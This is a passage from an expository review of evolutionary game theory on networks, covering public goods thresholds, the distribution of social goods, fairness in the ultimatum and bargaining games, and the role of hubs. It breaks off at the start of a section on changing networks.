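On a large regular network the condition reduces to a short count. A cooperator on a square lattice pays 5c, one c to each of its five groups. It gets rc/5 back from each group, or rc altogether. Under death-birth updating it also has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than its rival, just as in the donation game. Two neighbours on this lattice share two groups, the ones that they host themselves, so the additional cooperator is worth 2rc/5. The cooperator leads by

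rc + 2rc/5 − 5c

which is positive if r > 25/7, or about 3.6. Under pairwise comparison, the rivals are neighbours and have equally many cooperating neighbours. The middle term disappears, and the threshold is 5.

Indirect neighbours enter because a contribution reaches people two steps away. Each cooperator on the square lattice pays for 25 shares, one for each member of its five groups. Five of these shares return to the cooperator, eight go to its neighbours and twelve to people it has no link with. These twelve do not affect the comparison on this lattice, since both rivals have on average the same number of cooperators among their indirect neighbours. They do matter where there are triangles. Two neighbours who have a third neighbour in common share that neighbour's group too, so an additional cooperating neighbour is worth more. If C is the clustering coefficient, the threshold on a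 large regular network is

(k + 1)²/(k + 3 + (k − 1)C)

under death-birth updating and k + 1 under pairwise comparison. With eight neighbours, where C is 3/7, this gives 5.8 and 9.

The table below gives Wang and Su's thresholds for several large networks. The last column gives the value of r above which even the individuals with the fewest neighbours get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

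| Network | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth | Contribution pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 9 | 5.8 | 9 |
| One star | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two stars, joined hub to hub | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Very many stars, every hub linked to every other | 2 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Ceiling fan | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

On a star under death-birth updating, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation in the donation game, but r > 4 is enough in the public goods game. A leaf belongs to two groups, its own with two members and the hub's with everyone. A cooperating leaf contributes 2c in total and gets back rc/2 from its own group, plus a negligible amount from the hub's if there are many leaves. Everything else it receives either also reaches the other leaves or depends on the hub, which all leaves share. When the hub dies and the leaves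 compete to replace it, a cooperating leaf is therefore ahead of a defecting one exactly when rc/2 > 2c, or r > 4.

A star allows cooperation in this game because part of each contribution returns to the contributor, which never happens in the donation game. On a single star, and on lattices under pairwise comparison, selection favours only contributions that return at least as much to each contributor as it put in. On linked stars, selection also favours contributions that return less to each leaf than it put in. With summed payoffs and death-birth updating, the threshold for linked stars falls to 1, the value above which contributing creates a net benefit.

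### Does every network support cooperation?

Wang and Su computed the threshold for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight nodes. It was between 0 and 30 on about 99% of them under all three updating rules: pairwise comparison, death-birth and birth-death. The complete network was the only one on which no value of r favours cooperation. In the donation game, by contrast, about half of these networks cannot support cooperation under death-birth updating, and none can under the other two rules.

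The comparison makes the public goods game look better than it is. No group in these networks has more than eight members, so at r = 10 contributors in every group get back more from their own contribution than they put in. A threshold of 10 or 30 therefore means that selection opposes contributions that everyone would gain from making. Wang and Su acknowledge that there may be no dilemma when r exceeds the group size, but respond that individuals in the model copy each other rather than calculate their own gains. On the complete network, everyone belongs to the same groups and receives the same shares, so defectors always earn more than cooperators by the amount of the contribution. Copying then leads to defection even if r is far larger than the population. Other networks remove this obstacle by putting rivals in different groups.

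That is a real effect of structure, but it is different from the survival of costly cooperation. A fairer test would count the networks whose threshold is below the point at which contributors get back what they put in. The linked stars pass this test, and so do the lattices under death-birth updating.

On random networks of 100 nodes, the theory gives mostly familiar patterns:

- More links raise the threshold.
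- Triangles lower it noticeably under death-birth updating but not under pairwise comparison.
- More unequal degrees first lower the threshold slightly and then raise it.

The simulations used one network of each type, with about four neighbours per node on average. The small-world network (a ring with some links rewired at random) did best and the scale-free network did worst, as the earlier results for averaged payoffs would suggest.

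In four networks from the field, the threshold is between about 1.4 and 2.3 times the average degree, depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs are summed or averaged. In one of them, the alliance network of 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, the average tribe has 7.25 allies and the threshold is between about 13 and 17. The average group has only 8.25 members, so selection would favour contributions only when contributors in a typical group already got back more than they put in. Cooperation on this network is still easier in the public goods game than in the donation game, where the benefit must be at least 169 times the cost, if any benefit is enough. Wang and Su call public goods games a promising form of interaction for real-world cooperation, but conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in these populations.

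### Groups that are not neighbourhoods

A hypergraph is a network whose links, called hyperedges, can join any number of nodes. It can therefore show whether three people who all know each other meet in pairs or all together, which a network of pairwise links cannot. Each hyperedge represents a group that plays one public goods game, so groups no longer have to consist of a person and all their neighbours.

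*Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* reports that if all groups have the same size and the population approaches the well-mixed limit, the game follows the ordinary replicator equation. Cooperators then increase only if the synergy factor r exceeds the group size. Hubs and mixed group sizes change the outcome. The study also uses data on collaborations in science and technology to estimate how the synergy factor depends on group size, a relationship that most models assume.

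In groups, the value of a contribution can also depend on how many others contribute. In *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, each additional contribution is worth δ times the previous one (δ here is not the selection strength). Contributions reinforce each other if δ is above 1 and have diminishing returns if it is below 1. In a single group of ℓ players with no network, where the first contribution is worth b in total, a player gains by being the first to contribute only if b/c exceeds ℓ. When everyone contributes, nobody gains by stopping if b/c exceeds ℓ/δ^(ℓ − 1).

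| Group of four | Worth starting alone if b/c is above | Worth continuing when all contribute if b/c is above |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1.5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| δ = 1 | 4 | 4 |
| δ = 0.8 | 4 | 7.8 |

With δ = 1.5 and b/c = 2, universal contribution and universal defection are both stable, as in a stag hunt. With δ = 0.8 and b/c = 6, neither is stable, and only some players contribute, as in the snowdrift game. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) studies the same two effects on hypergraphs. Wang and Su's theory does not cover them because it assumes that every contribution is worth the same. According to Wang and Su, exact work on higher-order networks has mainly dealt with such nonlinear payoffs, but only in groups of up to three.

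### Three kinds of good

The threshold for cooperation says nothing about how its proceeds are distributed. On a regular network where everyone contributes, everyone earns the same. On an uneven network they do not, and the differences depend on what contributors produce. In *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2020), McAvoy, Allen and Nowak distinguish goods by whether the costs and benefits grow with the producer's number of neighbours, k:

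| Good | Producer pays | Each neighbour gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | kc | b | Giving each person in need as much blood as possible |
| Fixed | c | b/k | One blood donation, divided among those in need |
| Mixed | c | b | Looking after a park, or writing open-source software |

Unlike in the public goods game, producers in these models get nothing back from their own contributions. On a regular network, the three kinds of good differ only in the scale of b and c. The proportional good corresponds to the donation game with summed payoffs.

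Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1 on the star with 20 leaves, and that everyone produces:

| Good | Hub's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Fixed | 59 | −0.85 | 42 |
| Mixed | 59 | 2 | 99 |

With the fixed good, the population as a whole gains, but 20 of its 21 members would be better off if nobody produced anything. Each leaf gives the hub all the benefit it produces and gets back only a twentieth of what the hub gives.

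The total gain when everyone produces is positive for proportional and fixed goods if b exceeds c. For mixed goods, it is positive if b/c exceeds one divided by the average degree, because a single contribution can help many people. The poorest individuals can lose from a proportional or mixed good only if b is below c, but they can lose from a fixed good even if b is many times c.

McAvoy and colleagues calculated the thresholds for a co-authorship network of 379 scientists, assuming imitation updating and weak selection. They compared a lone producer with a lone non-producer.

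| Good | Threshold for b/c | Who loses when everyone produces |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 7.21 | Nobody |
| Fixed | 2.57 | 75 of the 379 at the threshold |
| Mixed | 0.85 | Some of the poorest, if b is below c |

Proportional goods harm nobody, but selection favours them only at a high benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c). Selection favours fixed goods at barely a third of that ratio, but they leave a fifth of the scientists worse off than if nobody had produced anything. The number of scientists who are worse off falls as b/c rises, and reaches zero only at b/c = 34. A scientist whose only co-author has 34 co-authors would set exactly this limit, since that scientist gives up c and receives b/34. Half of the total wealth is held by a smaller group of scientists under fixed and mixed goods than under proportional goods.

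McAvoy and colleagues proved that, under all three update rules they studied, selection favours proportional goods only if b exceeds c. In that case, nobody loses and everyone with at least one neighbour gains, but the gains are unequal because they grow in proportion to the number of neighbours.

### Cooperation that makes a population poorer

Fixed goods can spread even when they cost more than the benefit they provide. McAvoy and colleagues show this on a star with 500 nodes, under pairwise comparison, with a benefit of b = 0.1 and a cost of c = 1. If everyone produces, the hub earns 48.9 and each leaf loses almost 1, so the population loses 450 in total. Selection nevertheless favours producers over non-producers, both when it is weak and at a wide range of higher strengths. If new strategies are rare, the population spends up to about 64% of its time with everyone producing.

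This happens because the two strategies have unequal chances of getting started. A lone producer on a leaf earns −1, and a non-producing hub earns 0.1 from it. These differences are small, so the hub may copy the leaf by chance, and a few other leaves may then copy the hub. Once eleven leaves produce, the hub earns more than anyone else, and its neighbours tend to copy it. A lone non-producer on a leaf, by contrast, faces a hub that earns about 49, so the hub is unlikely to copy the leaf and the leaf is very likely to copy the hub. A population of producers is therefore hard to invade because its hub is rich, even though all its other members are poor.

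Such outcomes also occur on networks that are not perfect stars. McAvoy and colleagues computed thresholds under pairwise comparison for a million preferential-attachment networks of 100 nodes. For fixed goods, the threshold was often below 1, and at the threshold most of the population was worse off than if nobody produced. For proportional goods, the threshold was always above 1. Regular networks never favour producers of any of the three goods under this update rule, so unequal connectivity here makes cooperation both possible and harmful.

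If producers play tit-for-tat with their neighbours, the thresholds fall, but the payoffs once everybody cooperates are the same as without reciprocity. Repeated interaction can therefore make matters worse by helping harmful goods spread. On the co-authorship network, a high enough chance of meeting again allows fixed goods to spread even when b is below c, which selection would have prevented in one-off interactions.

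These numbers depend on the assumption that individuals judge success by payoff alone. A leaf in the model compares its payoff with the hub's and copies the hub, even though the same behaviour will never make a leaf rich. People who understood their own position would presumably stop contributing. The model illustrates a risk of copying successful people, which applies most clearly where people see how much others earn but not why.

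### Dividing the proceeds

Simulations with other assumptions also produce large inequalities. Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2017), in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games*, let players divide their contributions unevenly among their groups, based on their earnings in earlier rounds. The resulting payoffs followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few individuals hold much of the wealth, as in many real economies.

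One remedy is to pool part of the benefit. In McAvoy and colleagues' version, each producer of a fixed good puts a share θ of the benefit into a pool that everyone divides equally, and gives the rest to its neighbours as before. Everyone receives the same amount from the pool, so it doesn't change the payoff differences between individuals. Only the remaining (1 − θ)b influences which strategy spreads, while the cost is still c. The threshold therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − θ).

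On a star of 100 nodes with b = 2 and c = 1, each leaf loses unless producers pool about half of the benefit, which doubles the threshold. The co-authorship network needs less pooling. If producers there pooled 27% of the benefit, the threshold would rise from 2.57 to about 3.5, and at that benefit-to-cost ratio even the worst-placed scientist would gain. Without the pool, this takes a ratio of 34. A fairly modest amount of sharing thus removes all the harm, but the model assumes that every producer contributes to the pool and does not explain why they would. McAvoy and colleagues describe the pool as a kind of tax that an institution might collect.

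Cooperation is much harder to preserve when the rich are asked to give more. McAvoy and colleagues considered a "rich club", in which a few central individuals are linked to everyone and the others are linked only to them. With six central individuals and very many others, the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs under pairwise comparison approaches 0 for fixed goods and 23 for proportional goods. If the central individuals scale up their contributions of a fixed good until everyone benefits, the payoffs become those of a proportional good. Cooperation then needs the higher ratio, and the population usually ends up without any cooperation.

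In *Cooperation conflicts with equality when allocating public goods*, a theoretical paper published in *Nature* in 2026, Anzhi Sheng, Qi Su, Alex McAvoy, Long Wang and Joshua Plotkin analyse how rules for distributing the rewards of cooperation affect both willingness to cooperate and the resulting inequality. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, their main result is that cooperation tends to benefit well-connected individuals, and that a rule can increase cooperation by concentrating wealth. Plotkin summarises this as "equality and cooperation are often in conflict".

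Such a conflict can arise in the public goods game on a large star. Each leaf's group contains only the leaf and the hub. Suppose the hub takes a share q of that group's pool, while the members of the hub's own group still divide their pool equally. With summed payoffs, weak selection and pairwise comparison, the coalescence times give a threshold of r = 3/(4q). Under death-birth updating, where only the leaves compete, the threshold is 2/(1 − q).

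| Hub's share of each leaf's pool | Threshold, pairwise comparison | Threshold, death-birth | Leaf's payoff if all contribute, at r = 1.2 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| One half | 1.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 8 | −0.2 |

With r = 1.2 and pairwise comparison, equal shares would let everyone gain from universal cooperation, but selection does not favour it. If the hub takes three quarters, selection favours cooperation, but every leaf ends up worse off than if nobody had contributed. The hub's high income makes its behaviour spread, so a rule that enriches the hub makes cooperation spread faster.

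Under death-birth updating, by contrast, giving the leaves more raises both equality and cooperation. A leaf that keeps more of its own pool has more reason to contribute, and the hub's income does not matter because the hub never competes with a leaf. Greater equality on a star therefore reduces cooperation when people compare themselves with someone richer, but increases it when they compare themselves with others in the same position.

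## Fair offers in ultimatum games on networks

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any amount, so a proposer should offer as little as possible. People rarely behave this way. In *The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks*, Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues (2008) report that offers in experiments average 40% to 50% of the sum and that responders often reject offers below 20%.

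### Why offers fall in a well-mixed population

In network models, each player has an offer p, the share it gives away as proposer, and a threshold q, the lowest share it accepts as responder. Both are between 0 and 1. The sum to be split is 1, and two neighbours play twice, once in each role.

Suppose that A offers 0.4 and B offers 0.2, and that B accepts A's offer. The payoffs then depend on A's threshold:

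| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A rejects B's offer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A accepts B's offer | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A gains 0.2 by accepting, while B gains 0.8. In a large well-mixed population, B's gain hardly matters to A, because B is only one of many rivals. Players with low thresholds therefore earn more than players with high ones, and thresholds fall. Once most players accept small offers, players who make small offers earn more than players who make large ones, and offers fall too. In simulations where everyone played everyone, Kuperman and Risau Gusman (2007), in *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game*, observed that thresholds fell first and then caused offers to fall.

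A population of cooperators earns more than a population of defectors, but in the ultimatum game a population where everyone offers 0.1 and accepts it earns as much as one where everyone offers 0.5, which is 1 per neighbour. Fair players therefore gain nothing just from being next to each other, so a network can help them only through the rejection of offers.

### Rejection between neighbours

B is one of the few players whose strategies compete with A's for the same places on the network. By rejecting the offer of 0.2, A, the responder, gives up some money but stays ahead of B. This resembles the spite that selection can favour in small groups, since A accepts a loss to impose a larger one on a rival.

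Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000), in *The spatial ultimatum game*, found that much fairer offers evolve in a spatial population than in a well-mixed one. Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011), in *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*, put these offers at about 34% of the sum on both a ring and a lattice.

A ring shows how higher offers spread. Suppose that the residents make low offers and accept them, while a row of newcomers offers p and rejects anything lower. Each player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to payoff. Along the border, the payoffs are:

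| | Inner newcomer | Last newcomer | First resident | Second resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | 2 − p | 1 + p | 2 |
| With p = 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2 |

The newcomers take over the first resident's place with probability (2 − p)/5 and lose their own last place with probability (1 + p)/5. The row therefore grows on average if p is below 0.5, however low the residents' offers are. A row of only two newcomers grows on average only if p is below 0.43.

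This argument requires the newcomers' thresholds to be high enough that they reject the residents' low offers. If they accepted them, the first resident would earn more than the last newcomer and the row would shrink. But when everybody nearby makes similar offers, a low threshold doesn't reduce a player's earnings, so thresholds can drift down until low offers are advantageous again. This is probably one reason offers in these models often settle well below one half.

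Kuperman and Risau Gusman used the same kind of calculation to study the number of neighbours and the effect of triangles. The table gives the highest offer at which two adjacent newcomers increase on average. (The formulas printed in their appendix count only half of the surrounding residents, so these figures are recalculated with all of them.)

| Neighbours per player | Random regular network, almost no triangles | Ring with links to the nearest players, many triangles |
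|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

With more neighbours, each newcomer plays mostly with residents and loses money by rejecting their offers. Triangles in the network help the newcomers because the two then share neighbours, and a resident who faces both loses two deals instead of one.

Kuperman and Risau Gusman found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 players. Offers fell as players had more neighbours, and fell much faster on random networks than on rings. When they gradually rewired a ring without changing anyone's number of neighbours, the average offer declined almost in proportion to the clustering coefficient. The average offer was around one half on highly clustered networks. They suggest that differences in social organisation could explain why ultimatum offers vary between cultures, but they did not compare the model with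 any society's actual networks.

Local interaction may also affect fairness only when selection is strong. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution*, modelled proposers and responders as separate species, such as a plant and an insect that share a resource. Weak selection generally favoured fair strategies, with no significant difference between local and global interaction. Local interaction led to fairer strategies only as selection became stronger.

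### What the assumption p = q contributes

Many models assume that players are empathetic, meaning that they offer exactly the lowest share they would accept themselves (p = q). This assumption produces fair offers even without a network. When two empathetic players with different offers meet, only the higher offer is accepted. If one offers 0.4 and the other 0.3, the first keeps 0.6 and the second gets 0.4. As long as both offers are below one half, the more generous player earns more, so selection raises offers to one half.

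This happens in two stages if all offers are equally common at the start. Sinatra and colleagues show that a player offering x then earns, for each player met, x − 3x²/2 more than the average. This advantage is highest at x = 1/3 and negative above 2/3, so generous players disappear first. Offers begin to rise once most are below one half.

Measuring the network's own contribution requires letting p and q evolve separately. Iranzo and colleagues ran simulations with and without this separation on a lattice of 40 by 40 players with four neighbours each, under several copying rules. The table shows average final offers from 10,000 runs per setting. "Small errors" means that each copied number changes by up to 0.001.

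| Copying rule | p = q | p and q separate |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population, for comparison | About 0.5 | About 0 |
| Best neighbour, exact copies | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Best neighbour, small errors | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Best neighbour, small errors, roles drawn at random | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Random neighbour if it earns more, small errors | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If each player's offer p equals their acceptance threshold q, the lattice does not raise offers above the well-mixed level. With exact copying of the best neighbour, it keeps them below that level, because small clusters with different offers block each other and freeze in place. When p and q are separate, the lattice raises offers from almost nothing to between 0.34 and 0.40 under some rules. But with best-neighbour copying, small errors and fixed roles, offers collapse as they do without a network. The errors keep producing players with slightly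 lower offers and thresholds, and under this rule the population copies them, so offers fall step by step.

Under most of the rules, thresholds ended up only about 0.02 below offers, although the model did not link the two. *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game* describes the same tendency in small groups and networks. Iranzo and colleagues explain it by considering how a player can earn more than a single neighbour. If a player's threshold is far below their own offer, the neighbour can offer less and still be accepted. Against one random opponent, the best strategy is p = q = 1/2. If players must also avoid strategies that usually complete only one of the two deals, because those do badly with other neighbours, the best strategy is p = q = 1/4. The simulated offers mostly lie between these values. So p = q can reasonably describe the outcome of evolution on a network, but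 a model that assumes it from the start cannot show that the network made players fair.

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game*, list small population size and empathy among the conditions under which fair play can evolve without spatial structure.

### How finely players can choose

In a companion paper, *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012) let the offer p and the threshold q evolve separately and varied how precisely players could copy each other. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into N equal intervals. A player copied only the intervals containing a neighbour's offer and threshold, then drew new values at random within them. The players were on a square lattice and used pairwise comparison with a little noise.

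With three or five intervals, two strategies survived side by side, and both had thresholds in the lowest interval. With more intervals a single strategy took over the whole lattice. The table gives the middle of the winning intervals in most runs:

| Intervals | Offer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 161 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

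The winning offer was usually one interval above the winning threshold. If both lay in the same interval, players would reject half of the offers from their own kind, because the exact values are random. Offering one interval more avoids these rejections. That is a large concession when there are 11 intervals and a tiny one when there are 161.

The result also held when Szolnoki and colleagues rewired a tenth of the lattice's links. But accurate copying does not always promote fairness. In simulations by Iranzo and colleagues where each player took each role once, copying the best neighbour led to low offers with or without errors, and removing the errors raised the average offer only to 0.18.

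### Equal division among neighbours

A network can also favour an equal split when players cannot reject offers. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) studied a simpler bargaining game, in which two players divide ten dimes by stating their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Equal division often evolves in this game even without a network. In a well-mixed population with random starting shares, everyone ended up demanding five dimes in 62% of 100,000 runs. In most of the others, the population settled into a mixture of players demanding four and players demanding six. This mixture is stable but wasteful, because two players who demand six get nothing.

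Alexander and Skyrms then placed 10,000 players on a lattice, where each bargained with eight neighbours and copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. In the few exceptions, fewer than 17 players had demanded five at the start. To find out whether the copying rule or the neighbours caused the difference, they varied both, with 10,000 runs for each combination:

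| | Fixed neighbours | New random partners every generation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the most successful | 99.7% | 68% |
| Copy a more successful one, in proportion to success | 99.7% | 70% |

The fixed neighbours account for nearly all of the difference.

The reason again lies in the payoffs at the borders. A player who demands five and has only like-minded neighbours earns 40. Across a straight border, a player who demands six has at most five compatible neighbours, all demanding four, and so earns at most 30. The player opposite who demands five earns 35, so equal division advances. Greedier players can gain ground briefly. A player who demands nine and has five neighbours who demand one earns 45, and everyone nearby copies it. The copies then meet each other, get nothing, and lose the territory within two generations.

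In this game, clustering favours players who earn the most against others with the same strategy. Two players who demand five share all the money, two who demand four leave some unclaimed, and two who demand six get nothing. The ultimatum game gives fair players no such advantage, which helps to explain why its results on networks are weaker and depend more on the copying rule.

### What hubs can afford to offer

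Sinatra and colleagues compared random networks, where degrees vary little, with scale-free networks. Both had 10,000 players with four neighbours on average. Players summed their payoffs over all neighbours and copied better-off neighbours by the same kind of rule as in Santos and colleagues' hub simulations. There were three types of population:

- empathetic players, with p = q;
- "pragmatic" players, who want the same amount in both roles, so that p = 1 − q;
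- players whose p and q evolve separately.

Empathetic players on random networks ended up offering close to one half, and few offered more. On scale-free networks the most common offer was also about one half, but offers varied much more, and some players offered more than half.

To see the effect of hubs, suppose that everyone offers one half except one hub with 40 links, which offers p. Each of its neighbours also earns 1 from each of four other links. If p is above one half, the neighbours accept the hub's offers but the hub rejects theirs, so the hub earns 40(1 − p) and each neighbour earns 4 + p. If p is below one half, only the neighbours' offers are accepted, so the hub earns 20 and each neighbour earns 4.5.

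| Hub's offer | Hub's payoff | Each neighbour's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 4.7 |
| 0.88 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 4.95 |

A generous hub that has k links and offers p earns at least as much as its neighbours if k(1 − p) is at least the average degree plus p. When the average degree is 4, a hub with 40 links can offer up to 36/41, or about 0.88. Sinatra and colleagues use a simpler limit, 1 − (average degree)/k, which gives 0.90. A selfish hub also survives, whatever it offers, if it has at least nine links, which is twice the average degree plus one.

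Hubs therefore widen the range of offers in both directions. Once the neighbours copy the hub, all their deals go through and the hub earns 40 whatever offer they share. This large lead makes its strategy very hard to displace. In a single run, few strategies survive on a scale-free network, fewer than on a random network. The wide spread of offers comes from combining many runs in which different hubs prevailed.

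Pragmatic hubs can be even more generous. They accept almost anything when they offer a lot, so the deal goes through whichever side makes the offer. A pragmatic hub with 40 links that gives away the whole sum still gets one half from each neighbour, or 20 in total, while each neighbour earns 5.5. But a pragmatic player who offers less than half to neighbours who demand half completes no deals, so low offers disappear on both kinds of network.

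When offers (p) and acceptance thresholds (q) evolved separately, the most common offer was only about 0.3 on both random and scale-free networks. Nearly all players on random networks offered close to this amount, while offers on scale-free networks ranged from 0 to 1, with fewer above one half than below it. Most players offered at least the minimum they would accept.

All of this depends on players summing their payoffs over neighbours. If they averaged them instead, the hub offering 0.7 would earn 0.3 per neighbour while its neighbours earned 0.94, and the selfish hub would earn 0.5 while its neighbours earned 0.9. Both hubs would be displaced, and only the hub that offers one half like everyone else would earn as much as its neighbours.

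### Evidence that hubs make offers less fair

In some simulations, unequal degrees reduce fairness. *Effect of network topology on the evolutionary ultimatum game* (*European Physical Journal B*, 2016) models players who alternate between the two roles and decide based on their own net profit. A strategy consists of an offer and a lowest acceptable net profit, which can be negative. The study varied neighbourhood size, long-distance links and degree heterogeneity separately. Outcomes were closer to the selfish prediction on heterogeneous networks than on homogeneous ones.

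This rules out the general claim that hubs promote fairness, but it does not directly contradict the results of Sinatra and colleagues, because the two models define acceptance differently. The hub calculation gives no reason to expect either more or less fairness, since selfish and generous hubs can both survive. Whether the population becomes fairer depends on which hubs win, and details such as the acceptance rule can influence that.

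Hubs behave differently when the copying rule is replaced. In a second set of simulations, Sinatra and colleagues removed the poorest player in the population and all its neighbours after each round, and put players with random strategies in their places. A player who exploits its neighbours then risks being removed with them. With separate p and q, hubs on scale-free networks became generous, offering about half or more and accepting offers below 20%. With p = q, hubs offered very little and poorly connected players offered about 75%.

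Eguíluz and Tessone (2007), in *Critical behavior in an evolutionary model of altruistic behavior with social structure*, had simulated almost the same model with p = q, and found the opposite for hubs. Players with high offers were more likely to survive if they were hubs, because they could make enough deals to offset what they gave away. The most common offer was about one half. Sinatra and colleagues ran their simulations up to ten times longer and stressed that this kind of selection settles slowly, which may explain the difference. How empathetic hubs behave under this rule remains uncertain.

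### Who gets to propose

In these models, everyone plays both roles equally often. In real bargaining, the proposer is often the better-placed party, such as an employer or an investor. Teixeira, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment*, tested what happens when a player's number of links determines its role.

They used a group version of the game in which each player and its neighbours form a group, as in the public goods game. One member offers the others a total share p of the sum, split equally, and each accepts or rejects its part. The deal goes through only if at least a fraction M of the responders accept. A parameter α sets how a member's number of links affects its chance of proposing. At α = −2, a member with one link fewer than another is about seven times as likely to propose. At α = 0 everyone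 has the same chance, and at α = 2 the advantage goes to the better-connected member. The networks were scale-free and had 1,000 players. Payoffs were summed and strongly affected copying.

Average offers were highest when poorly connected players proposed. When hubs proposed, they earned about five times as much per game as poorly connected players with M = 0.1, and about three times as much with M = 0.9. A strict voting rule therefore reduces this inequality, because a hub must then satisfy nearly everyone.

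Two linked hubs with nine leaves each show why the proposer's position matters. If the leaves propose, each hub earns most of its payoff from its leaves' offers. When the leaves of one hub offer 0.5, those of the other offer 0.2, and the responders accept, the first hub earns about 4.6 and the second about 1.9. The second hub therefore tends to copy the first, and the second hub's leaves then copy their hub. Leaves can spread their strategy only through their hub, which earns more when its leaves offer more. If the hubs propose, a hub earns more by offering little, and its leaves earn something only if they accept.

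Having poorly connected players propose also raised the average payoff. Each proposal distributes exactly 1 if accepted and nothing if rejected, so a higher average means that groups rejected fewer proposals. In this model, where players divide money that nobody had to produce, a fairer division did not reduce total income. On the star in the public goods game, by contrast, a rule that gave leaves more could prevent cooperation altogether.

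The effect of α was less regular in larger groups. With an average of 8 or 16 neighbours and a lax voting rule, choosing proposers at random led to the lowest offers, even lower than when hubs proposed. The advantage of choosing poorly connected proposers held for every network size and voting rule that Teixeira and colleagues tested.

### The cost of promoting fairness through hubs

If a hub's strategy spreads so easily, an outside institution might make a whole population fair by influencing a few hubs. In *Pinning control of social fairness in the Ultimatum game*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed some players at p = q = 0.5 and let the others copy each other as usual. In a random network of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, they needed about 80 fixed players to bring everyone to an even split reliably. Fixing between 20 and 80 worked only in some runs. In a scale-free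 network of the same size, fixing the largest hub was enough, even with 10,000 players. It still worked when they fixed the hub periodically, for only 2% of the time. It took about 25 players with a tenth as many links to replace one hub.

Real hubs would probably want payment to behave fairly. In *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness*, Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues (2022) modelled an institution that pays a bonus to fair players. Players offered either 0.6 or 0.1 and had a high or low threshold for accepting offers. The networks had 2,000 players, again with four neighbours on average. The institution could pay fair players only when fairness was rare in the whole population, only when it was rare among their own neighbours, or only if they were among the best-connected. For each scheme, Cimpeanu and colleagues searched for the cheapest version that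 reached a given share of fair proposers.

| Share of players making the high offer | Based on whole population | Based on neighbours | Paying hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 169,000 | 113,000 | 67,000 |
| At least 90% | 176,000 | 113,000 | 143,000 |
| At least 99% | 294,000 | 113,000 | 513,000 |

In a fair population, the players together earn about 4,000 per round, so total payments of 113,000 equal about 28 rounds of income. This is small for a run of 500,000 rounds because payments largely stop once nearly everyone is fair.

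Paying the ten best-connected players was the cheapest way to reach the 75% target but the most expensive way to reach 99%, because the hubs' influence did not extend to the outermost players. The contrast was larger on scale-free networks with many triangles, where paying hubs cost about 25,000 for the 75% target and 1.26 million for the 99% target, while the neighbourhood scheme cost 123,000 for either.

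Zheng and colleagues reached nearly complete fairness with a single hub, but they could fix that hub's strategy. In the payment model, hubs could always copy an unfair neighbour, and unfair players could persist far from any hub. The two models also use different strategies and copying rules, so the difference in cost does not reflect control of the hub alone.

The cheapest neighbourhood scheme paid players with high thresholds, whether or not they made high offers themselves. Rewarding players who refuse low offers also fits how fairness spreads on a ring, where generous players persist only as long as they reject offers from less generous neighbours.

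## Networks that change or overlap

On a fixed network, a player who refuses a low offer stays linked to the person who made it. Real people can often leave a bad partner, and links also form and break for reasons unrelated to anyone's behaviour. Both kinds of change can make cooperation possible where a fixed network would rule it out, but some changes make it harder.

### Leaving a defector

Many real networks have too many links for the rule b/c > k to favour cooperation at any plausible benefit. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) asked whether cooperators could survive on such networks if individuals could choose their neighbours, in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*. Their simulations start with 1,000 individuals, half of them cooperators. Each individual has 30 random neighbours and adds up its payoffs from all of them.

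Everyone, including defectors, earns more from a cooperating neighbour than from a defecting one, so everyone is dissatisfied with a link to a defector. At each step, either someone compares payoffs with a random neighbour and may copy it, or the two ends of a link reconsider their connection:

| Link | Who wants to leave | What happens |
|---|---|---|
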